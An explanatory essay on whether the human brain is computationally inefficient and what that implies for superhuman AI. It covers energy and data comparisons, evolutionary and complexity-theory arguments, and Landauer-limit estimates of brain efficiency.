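# Is the human brain computationally inefficient, and does that make superhuman AI possible?

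## What it means to call a brain inefficient

Some researchers consider the human brain poorly engineered because its parts are slow and it is easily distracted, and they expect machines to surpass it one day by a wide margin. Others note that it runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb and learns a language from the talk around it, and they conclude that it is close to the best that physics allows.

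Some neuroscientists hold a version of the second view. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, which draws on the Cambridge theorist Simon Laughlin among others, suggests that adding neurons or speeding them up would soon run into physical limits. Writers on AI disagree more sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects machines to far surpass people, has estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than thermodynamics permits. That bound rests on the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) puts the gap at about one order of magnitude, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues against Cannell. Physics can settle only part of this disagreement, because people sometimes mean different things by "efficient".

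### Output per unit of what?

Efficiency is a ratio: how much of some output a system delivers per unit of some cost. Change the cost and the verdict can change with it. Six costs come up in arguments about the brain, the first five of them on Cannell's list:

- Energy. Energy efficiency is useful computation per joule.
- Time, or how long the system takes to produce an answer.
- Size, the volume that a given amount of computation takes up.
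- Steps of computation: how many operations must follow one another, and how much circuitry they need, before a task is finished.
- Data. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill; the literature often calls it sample efficiency.
- Share of time on the task, as against sleep, upkeep and daydreaming.

A brain can be inefficient by one of these standards and efficient by another, as the firing rate of neurons shows. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, has reviewed research on how fast neurons should signal. A neuron can fire at most about 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at about 250. The average is 4, which is far too slow by the standard of information per second. But information per unit of energy peaks somewhere under 10 firings a second, so by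 that standard the average is about right.

The choice of output matters as much. Cannell's case for an efficient brain concerns tasks the brain evolved to do, such as recognising objects by sight. He concedes in a footnote that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for multiplying large numbers, which pocket calculators do better than people. He also leaves out what he calls software efficiency, meaning how well a person's learned methods suit the task, so someone who does long division badly may still have an efficient brain.

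### Neurons and synapses

The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep charged atoms at different concentrations inside and outside, which maintains a small voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires. Channels in the membrane open, charge rushes in, and a brief voltage spike travels down the axon.

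The far end of the axon comes very close to other neurons, and each of these meeting points is a synapse. A spike that arrives there can release molecules that drift across the gap and open channels in the next cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. According to Quanta Magazine, only about one spike in five releases any molecules. A synapse's weight is how strongly a spike affects the next cell, and it changes with the history of activity in both cells. Much of learning consists of such changes. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, though published counts differ by a factor of two or more.

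This is the textbook outline, and neuroscientists do not know how much it leaves out. Supporting cells and slower chemical signals may also do some of the computing. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped the connections between its 302 neurons by 1986, but at the time of the report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

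### How an artificial network learns

An artificial neural network follows the outline of this scheme without the chemistry. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a parameter, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Parameters play roughly the same role as synaptic weights, which is why people compare the number of parameters in a network with the number of synapses in a brain, although a synapse is a small chemical system rather than a single number.

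A language model is a network that reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a count of tokens is not the same as a count of words, since one word can make several tokens. The difference is small compared with the gaps discussed below. Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual next token. A method called backpropagation then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the program adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. The process repeats over trillions of tokens. Because each token provides one more prediction to correct, Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence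 systems* (2026) treats the token as the natural unit of a language model's training data.

Developers usually train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with a reward for success. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, whereas a brain's synapses keep changing for life.

A learner's prior is what it already knows or assumes before it starts a new task. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent some sixteen years watching things move and collide. The teenager looks far more data-efficient if only the 20 hours count as training data than if the sixteen years count too. The same is true of a language model that learns a new task from three examples after training on much of the internet.

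Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and that its main stage of training covered 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that stage took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

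The matching figure for a brain is much less certain. Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain does. Most estimates of this kind multiply the number of synapses by how often spikes cross them and by an assumed number of operations per crossing, so they share the same weaknesses. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can estimate how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river, but the steel bridge has no true number of bricks in it. At the middle of his range, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would have used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP after twenty years, a fifteenth of what DeepSeek used. At the top of the range, it would have used about six times more than DeepSeek. So nobody can yet say whether the brain or the model learned with less compute.

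### Brain and machine side by side

The other measures allow a firmer comparison, at least in their raw numbers.

| Measure | Human brain | Current AI | Favours | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 1,037 megawatts of capacity at the largest data centre | Brain | A data centre does many jobs at once; the gap per job is far smaller |
| Speed | 4 firings a second on average, hundreds at most | Clocks of about 2 billion cycles a second | AI | How clock speed translates into speed of thought |
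| Size | A little over a litre; about 100 trillion synapses | Buildings full of chips; 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters in two large open models | Brain | The synapse count, and whether a synapse equals a parameter |
| Steps of computation | A dozen to a hundred to recognise something | 61 layers for each token in one large model | Neither | What counts as one step |
| Data | Hundreds of millions of words by adulthood | Tens of trillions of tokens | Brain | Whether to count sights, sounds and inherited priors |
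| Share of time on the task | Sleeps, tires, loses attention | Can run day and night | AI | No agreed way to measure it |

People quote the energy row most, and it needs the most care. The conventional figure for the brain is 20 watts, which Psychiatric Times (2026) repeats, though Cannell uses 10. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) provides the data-centre figure, which is for Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. At 20 watts per brain, the site could power about 52 million brains. But Epoch AI's number is the power the site's computers can draw, which may be more than they actually use. It is also an estimate, and about four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In addition, a site like this can serve a great many users at once.

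The comparison looks very different when we count energy per finished job, and the result depends on which energy we include. A blogger's rough estimate, *llms are as energy efficient as brains*, considers a task that takes a person 404 minutes. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses about 135 watt-hours. A model finishes in four and a half minutes and uses between 50 and 500. Neither has a clear lead on these numbers, but the model uses less if we count the energy used by the person's whole body. The brain uses less if we count only the extra energy it needs for the task. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that hard mental work uses only 5% more energy than rest, as Quanta Magazine reports. That extra 5% comes to under 7 watt-hours, far less than the model uses.

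None of these calculations includes the energy used to learn the skill. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) compare learning and adaptation over a lifetime and find the brain orders of magnitude more efficient. The two can still be nearly tied on a single job, because a company trains a model once and the energy used is spread over an immense number of jobs.

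The speed ratio depends on the firing rate and clock speed used. Cannell compares a ceiling of about 1,000 firings a second with a clock of 1 billion cycles a second and gets a factor of a million. A more usual ceiling of a few hundred firings, compared with 2 billion cycles, gives about ten million. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares try to allow for a spike doing more than a clock tick. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book, they suppose that the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, and still estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. They acknowledge that this covers passing the spike along but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Firing rates are also a poor measure of how fast a whole person gets anything done, which some researchers put at only 10 bits per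 second.

The size row gives the brain a hundred trillion synapses, which is more adjustable connections than any published model has. The largest model in the table is K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. This comparison favours the brain on capacity but might favour the machine on efficiency, because the machine writes competent prose and working programs with a small fraction of the connections.

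The brain and current AI models are closest in the number of sequential steps they compute. People recognise complex scenes in between a tenth of a second and a second, and each stage of neural processing takes about ten milliseconds, so Cannell estimates that a dozen to a hundred stages are enough, which he takes as a sign of a very economical design. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of similar depth, with 61 layers. However, a model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so a thousand-token answer from this one takes about 61,000 layers in sequence.

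The brain learns from far less data than large models do. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the gap between young children and large models at four to six orders of magnitude.

### Superhuman AI, and three questions about it

Superhuman AI means an AI system, or a set of systems, that matches people on virtually all cognitive tasks and clearly exceeds them on many. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) uses a similar definition, which requires a substantial lead on "some" tasks. AI cannot exceed people on every task, because people already play noughts and crosses perfectly. The definition includes sets of systems because no single brain can do every job that some human can do. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole population, with each task done by someone good at it.

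An inefficient brain is only one reason superhuman AI might be possible. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy its body gets from food. Even if Cannell is right that no machine could do much more computation per joule than a brain does, a machine could still be the size of a warehouse and draw a million times the power.

Whether *people can build it* is a separate question. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes, which is possible because it just occurred, but which people may never be able to recreate on purpose. AI Impacts does not think minds are like that, partly because AI already does many of the things human minds do. Carlsmith is more guarded. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match a brain, but only with the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

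The brain's efficiency matters most to how soon and how cheaply superhuman AI could be built. Cannell argues that if the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits on energy efficiency, computers that match it could still improve by about that much, and might quickly surpass it by a wide margin. If the brain is already near those limits, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, and further progress will be slower. Data efficiency has a less obvious effect on the price. The 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models learn thousands to millions of times less efficiently than people, but can still be profitable because a developer can spread the cost of one training run over billions of sessions.

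## Arguments from evolution

One argument that superhuman AI is possible is that evolution produced human intelligence under limits that engineers don't face. It worked through small changes to older animals, using living cells, in a species that had to find its own food and give birth through a narrow pelvis. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if people happened to have the most intelligence that any system can have. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, describes the human level as "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker".

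### The premises

AI Impacts begins its argument with the existence of brains, which shows that physics allows human-level intelligence. However, no single brain can do every human job, and a machine that could might need far more storage than a brain and cost far more to run. AI Impacts answers that people together already do every task, each at the cost of one person's labour.

The next premise is that we know of no reason to think people are near the limit of possible performance. They are near it on some tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, though a machine might do these faster or more cheaply. The board game Go leaves much more room for improvement. AI Impacts thinks a wide range of tasks are like Go, but admits that it has not seen a careful count of them.

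The remaining premises are that machines have advantages brains lack, and that people can build what physics allows. The last premise is the most doubtful. People may know that something is possible but be unable to turn a description of it into instructions for making it. For example, hash functions, which scramble data into short codes, are designed so that it is easy to compute the code for a given input but practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen code. Or people may have the instructions but lack the means to carry them out, as with placing every drop in a waterfall. AI Impacts sees no sign of either problem for intelligence. That seems right about the means, since AI already runs on mass-produced chips. It is less obviously right about the instructions, because neuroscientists can study working brains and still cannot write down how brains work.

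The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He acknowledges the objection that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. The objection about luck has some force because creatures who can ask how intelligence arose will always find that it arose on their own planet, however many planets it failed to arise on. The existence of people is therefore good evidence that intelligence is possible, but much weaker evidence that evolution produces it easily.

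### What machines have that brains lack

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that machines have over brains, five of them in hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The most familiar hardware advantage is the speed of the components. Bostrom adds that a brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, so it has to do a great deal in parallel, and many useful algorithms can't be split up that way.

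Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system that communicates at the speed of light could be as big as a dwarf planet. The biological limit is still about eighty times the size of a human brain, which suggests that skulls and food supply limited the size of our brains well before signal speed did.

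The other hardware advantages Bostrom lists for machines are the number of computing elements, memory and reliability. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Neurons are noisier than transistors, so the brain may need several neurons to carry one bit reliably. Brains also tire within hours and start to decline within decades.

His five software advantages get less attention and may matter more:

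- Editing. Researchers can change a program and watch what happens, which is very hard to do with a living brain.
- Copying. A program can fill all the available hardware with exact copies of itself, whereas every human child starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learned.
- Shared goals. Identical copies with a common goal would avoid many of the quarrels that slow down human organisations.
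- Shared memory. A billion copies could pool what each had learned in the past hour, provided they store it in a common format.
- New modules. Seeing feels effortless because people have dedicated neural machinery for it, but they have to write programs and plan businesses with clumsier general-purpose thinking. A machine could have dedicated machinery for those as well.

Some of these advantages are more certain than others. Any AI that exists as data can be copied. Hourly memory sharing is less certain, because today's models normally keep the same parameters while people use them. Extra hardware helps only if the design can make use of it. Bostrom notes that sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours. Elephants have roughly 267 billion neurons to our 86 billion, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, though he adds that their huge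 bodies take up many of those neurons.

Nick Bostrom has also suggested, in a remark quoted on organism.earth, that humans may be "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled this niche because we got there first. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, civilisation would have started soon after some population became just capable of it, and evolution has had little time to improve on the result in the few thousand years since. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is at a maximum, but we can't tell from it how far below the maximum we are.

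### Natural selection as an engineer

In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the human mind is a kluge, engineers' slang for a clumsy solution that works, because evolution adds new abilities to old parts instead of redesigning the whole. Memory is one of his examples. A computer stores each item at a known address and retrieves it exactly, whereas people recall things through cues and context, and similar memories blur together.

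However, a feature that looks clumsy may be a sensible compromise. Neurons save energy by firing only about four times a second, for example, even though this makes them look slow. Cannell's case that the brain is near physical limits also depends on natural selection being a capable optimiser. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, accept that it often is. They write that evolution has produced systems far more complex than anything engineers had designed, and that doctors struggle even to repair these systems. They mention a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900.

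Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose a test for drugs, genetic changes and other ways of improving human beings, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. The test is to ask why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can think of a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer, and all of them apply to the brain.

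Conditions may have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (60% in newborns), which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A bigger head also made birth more dangerous, and a longer childhood would have been riskier than it is now. Cheap food and Caesarean sections have relaxed these limits for people, and AI developers never faced them. The demands on the brain have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, suggests that being easily distracted helped our ancestors notice predators and became a handicap only when people had to look at spreadsheets for hours.

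Another possibility is that we want something evolution never selected for. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, and the ability to prove theorems probably never did much to increase their number. Bostrom and Sandberg give the analogy of a mediocre mechanic who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude tank for collecting rainwater. Similarly, engineers can build machines that beat the brain at arithmetic without being better designers than evolution overall.

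Bostrom and Sandberg's last answer is that some improvements were out of evolution's reach. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water with weak chemical forces, so animals could not have evolved silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a large one would help. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection works against shrinking it. Evolution is also slow. By their figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. An engineer can work backwards from a goal and make all the necessary changes at once.

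There are therefore good reasons to think that a better brain is possible. But the challenge concerns adjustments to a body that already works. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than building a car from scratch. Developing AI is more like building the car. AI developers avoid the hidden side effects of tinkering with a living body, but they also lose the benefit of what evolution has already got right.

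### Does the conclusion need an inefficient brain?

Even if no machine of the same size and power could think better than a brain, developers who matched the brain could still build a larger machine or run a thousand copies. Kaj Sotala, who has written on the advantages of digital minds, counts any hardware beyond what a machine needs to match a brain as an advantage. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a world-champion Go player emerges from millions of children and takes more than fifteen years to train, while AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, can be copied to another computer.

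Superhuman AI therefore does not require the brain to be inefficient. Inefficiency would help, because a machine could then match the brain with less hardware and be cheaper to build. The benefit of speed and numbers without better thinking depends on the job. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, although a system that did a year's legal work overnight would clearly exceed people on a task where time matters. In other fields, the speed of thinking may not be what limits progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing papers faster, because the experiments that would settle it have not been done.

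An inefficient brain is not sufficient for superhuman AI either. If the brain is badly designed, a better design exists, but engineers still have to find it. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) criticises the related argument that because the least and most able humans have almost identical brains, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top. Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one of those takes an afternoon, but getting from the first car ever to reach the same low speed to a working rocket car takes about two centuries. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, less able people have the same design with more faults in it, and we can learn little from them about how hard the design is to match or improve. Grace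 was writing about the pace of progress, and in the comments below the essay she agrees that AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

The conclusion does need a way of building human-level AI that keeps working beyond human level, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children would not make them cleverer. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers who have built a system at one level can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so the argument is stronger on this point than it was in 2010.

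Chalmers considers the possibility that human intelligence is at a local maximum, where no small change in design would improve it. He replies that designs can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably help, and that designers can also jump to a very different design that looks promising. He offers this as a judgement of plausibility, and it would be more convincing if we knew what the space of possible minds looked like.

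### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningful idea?

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that there are many kinds of thinking and no single scale on which machines could overtake people. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly describes human minds as specialised for surviving on this planet. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so machines that each do one thing will outperform a machine that does everything.

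Much of this may be true without ruling out superhuman AI, if we define it by performance on tasks. A system can beat people at contract law and at protein chemistry even if no common scale covers both. Kelly accepts that machines collectively already exceed people physically, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. A set of AI systems could do the same for mental work. The trade-off between breadth and skill is also sharpest when resources are fixed. A brain has to fit its abilities into a little over a litre, whereas a developer can add a specialised model for each new skill.

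Kelly also asks why we should assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He is right that believers in unlimited intelligence have no evidence for it. But superhuman AI only requires the limit to be above the human level, and the evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that. Human intelligence evolved in a primate that lived on foraged food, and it would be a coincidence if the most such an animal could achieve were also the most that physics allows.

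The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more technical argument for specialisation, quoted at length in Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by being suited to them, and Chollet argues that human intelligence is suited to human problems. People are quite good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. They also struggle to reason about four dimensions or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same point about vision. If a surgeon shuffled the million fibres in a baby's optic nerve, all the information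 would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as others do.

Yampolskiy takes the same examples as evidence that intelligence beyond the human level is possible. If people are specialised, there must be learnable things they cannot learn, and machines already do some of them, such as predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Chollet largely agrees, writing that there is "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". He also notes that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including the many that never arise in our universe and make up the majority, so it does not prevent one learner from beating another on all the problems anyone cares about.

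Yampolskiy's examples don't support his broader claim that artificial general intelligence would be the same thing as superintelligence. The claim follows from his definition of artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn anything learnable, but the definition gives no reason to think that anyone can build such a system. If Chollet is right that people learn quickly because they start with the right assumptions about the world, developers also need to find a source of equally good assumptions for a machine. The human genome is small, so evolution could store only a limited number of them there.

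### Computational complexity as a ceiling

Some problems become impractical for any computer to solve as they grow. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. Ten cities have 181,440 possible tours and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶. There are faster methods than checking every tour, but for every known method that guarantees the shortest one, the time needed in the worst case still grows very quickly with the number of cities. If most important problems are like this, a much more intelligent machine might do only slightly better than people.

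The writer Ramez Naam applies this to the design of AI. If the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it, and capable of twice the effort, can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so progress stalls. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could copy itself to get a mind at 100% of its level. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable system might be able to buy more.

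Gwern replies more broadly that the ceiling depends on a chain of assumptions, most of them weak. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but real users seldom need to solve the worst case or find an exact answer. Researchers have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a tour of 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the best. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so one system may run a million times faster than another even if the time they need grows equally steeply with the size of the problem.

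A small advantage can matter a great deal when it repeats. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading chess program in 2016. By the standard formula, the program should score about 94% per game, so, ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But small advantages will not build up like this in every kind of work.

The essay makes a good case that complexity theory sets no useful ceiling at the human level, but it does not show that the gains above that level are large. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway growth in machine intelligence. If one generation of AI improves on its designers by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%. That might still be enough for superhuman AI, which by definition needs only a clear lead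 on many tasks, but it would not be enough for the machines many writers fear or hope for.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot get there

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists made a more direct challenge in 2024. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows beyond any practical budget. They consider it useful to view human thinking as a form of computation, so they don't dispute that brains show such a system is possible, but they reject the inference that a learning process can therefore find one.

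Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out the proof and then disputes it. The learner receives examples of situations together with what people do in them. It must find a program, no longer than some set length, that picks an acceptable behaviour more often than chance. In symbols, the program A has to satisfy

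Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours acceptable in s, B is the set of all behaviours, and n is the problem size. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too fast as n grows.

The proof connects this task to a problem already known to be intractable. The problem is to examine strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If someone had a learner that could imitate people, they could apparently give it these labelled strings and see whether it found a program that beat chance. Because that would solve an intractable problem, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no practical learner of this kind can exist.

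Guerzhoy objects that the examples change their meaning halfway through the argument. The informal argument is about a learner that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and the photographs people react to contain objects with edges and surfaces. A learner could succeed on such data and fail completely on the artificial strings. The proof establishes only that no practical method can learn every possible function, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

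He points out that the proof's mathematics is unchanged if "human-level AI" is replaced throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to recognise those images is intractable, but neural networks have been learning to do it since 2012.

One possible repair is to find some human behaviour that is as unpredictable as the artificial strings. People can follow a recipe for scrambling a message, for instance, and no learner could predict the scrambled text without the key. Guerzhoy thinks such a case would be too contrived to matter, because nobody needs an AI to guess the output of a secret code it has never seen. A successful repair would also have to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learners whose built-in assumptions suit the task, as those of some neural networks suit natural images. He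 does not claim to have proved the opposite. Assumptions good enough for learning everything people do may never be found, but no one has proved mathematically that they cannot exist.

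## Calculations from physics

Yudkowsky and Cannell agree on roughly how much energy the brain uses, but their estimates of how far it falls short of what physics permits differ by about five orders of magnitude. Most of the difference comes from what each counts as a single operation.

### The Landauer limit

A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so afterwards only one state is possible. Physicists describe the number of states a system could be in by its entropy, which is k ln W for W equally likely states. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. Heat Q released into surroundings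 at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A machine operating at that limit on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that a computer could in theory do arbitrarily complicated calculations with very few erasures, with a manageable increase in memory and computation. Engineers call this reversible computing. Neither brains nor today's chips work this way, so both sides of the dispute mostly set it aside.

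### A sum that makes the brain look wasteful

To compare the brain with the limit, we have to divide its energy by some number of operations. The usual choice is the synaptic event, in which one spike arrives at one synapse and has some effect. The figures from Quanta Magazine (four spikes a second per neuron, one in five of which releases any molecules) suggest about 80 trillion such events a second across 100 trillion synapses. Most estimates are close to this or up to ten times higher, which gives:

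20 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ events per second = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event

20 watts ÷ 10¹⁵ events per second = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event

These results are about 70 million and 7 million times the Landauer limit. If a synaptic event only erases about one bit, the brain wastes nearly all of its energy.

Yudkowsky made this case in the discussion around a prize contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran on the forum LessWrong to get Cannell's technical claims checked. A single spike releases around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane. The cells then have to pump the molecules and ions back. Each of these steps is irreversible and uses energy. Yudkowsky could not see how such a system could come within three orders of magnitude of the limit.

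Synapses don't use all of the brain's 20 watts, since the brain also has to keep its cells alive. The preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* assigns only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Even with so little power assigned to computation, it estimates that neurons are 10⁸ times less efficient as computers than the ideal.

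### Cannell's sum

*Brain Efficiency* begins from the observation that a switch built to run exactly at the Landauer limit would be useless. Heat keeps particles in constant random motion, and now and then a jolt is strong enough to flip a bit. For a bit held in place by an energy barrier E, the chance of an error is roughly

p = e^(−E/kT)

If E is kT ln 2, then p is one half and the bit is no more reliable than a coin toss. Engineers usually measure such small energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. An electron gains 0.07 electronvolts from the voltage a neuron works at, and at that energy the chance of an error is about 7%. At 1 electronvolt it is below one in 10¹⁶.

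Cannell then asks what a synapse does. In his view it multiplies the incoming signal by the synapse's weight, with a precision of about 8 bits at the more precise synapses, which means that it can tell 256 levels apart. It does this in analogue form, so the size of a signal corresponds to a number of charged particles. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so N particles can represent only about √N distinguishable levels. To get 256 levels takes 256², or about 65,000 particles. Cannell's figure, which allows for particles that go astray, is 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, the least energy for one multiplication is

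100,000 × 0.1 electronvolts = 10,000 electronvolts ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

This comes to 0.16 watts for 10¹⁴ events a second and 1.6 watts for 10¹⁵. Cannell rounds this to 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts and that its wiring needs about as much energy as its synapses, so he concludes that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a machine of its size.

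He also finds some support in biology. The calculation requires about 100,000 charge carriers, which is about the same as published estimates of how many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical synaptic event.

### What counts as one operation

Both calculations divide a similar power by the same number of events. Yudkowsky's side compares the result with 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the energy needed to erase one bit, whereas Cannell compares it with 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, the energy needed for an 8-bit multiplication. The second benchmark is about 500,000 times the first, which is enough to make the brain look nearly perfectly efficient instead of extremely wasteful.

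Cannell's main argument for the higher energy estimate is that a synapse has to do everything a parameter's circuitry does in an artificial network. It stores a weight, applies it to a signal and adjusts it during learning. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, because each adjustment is tiny and would be lost to rounding in a less precise weight. However, the synapse measurements he cites, which come from the hippocampus, average around 5 bits. The number of particles needed for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of levels it must distinguish, so a 5-bit multiplication needs only about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than an 8-bit one. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but replies that the few very precise ones use most of the energy.

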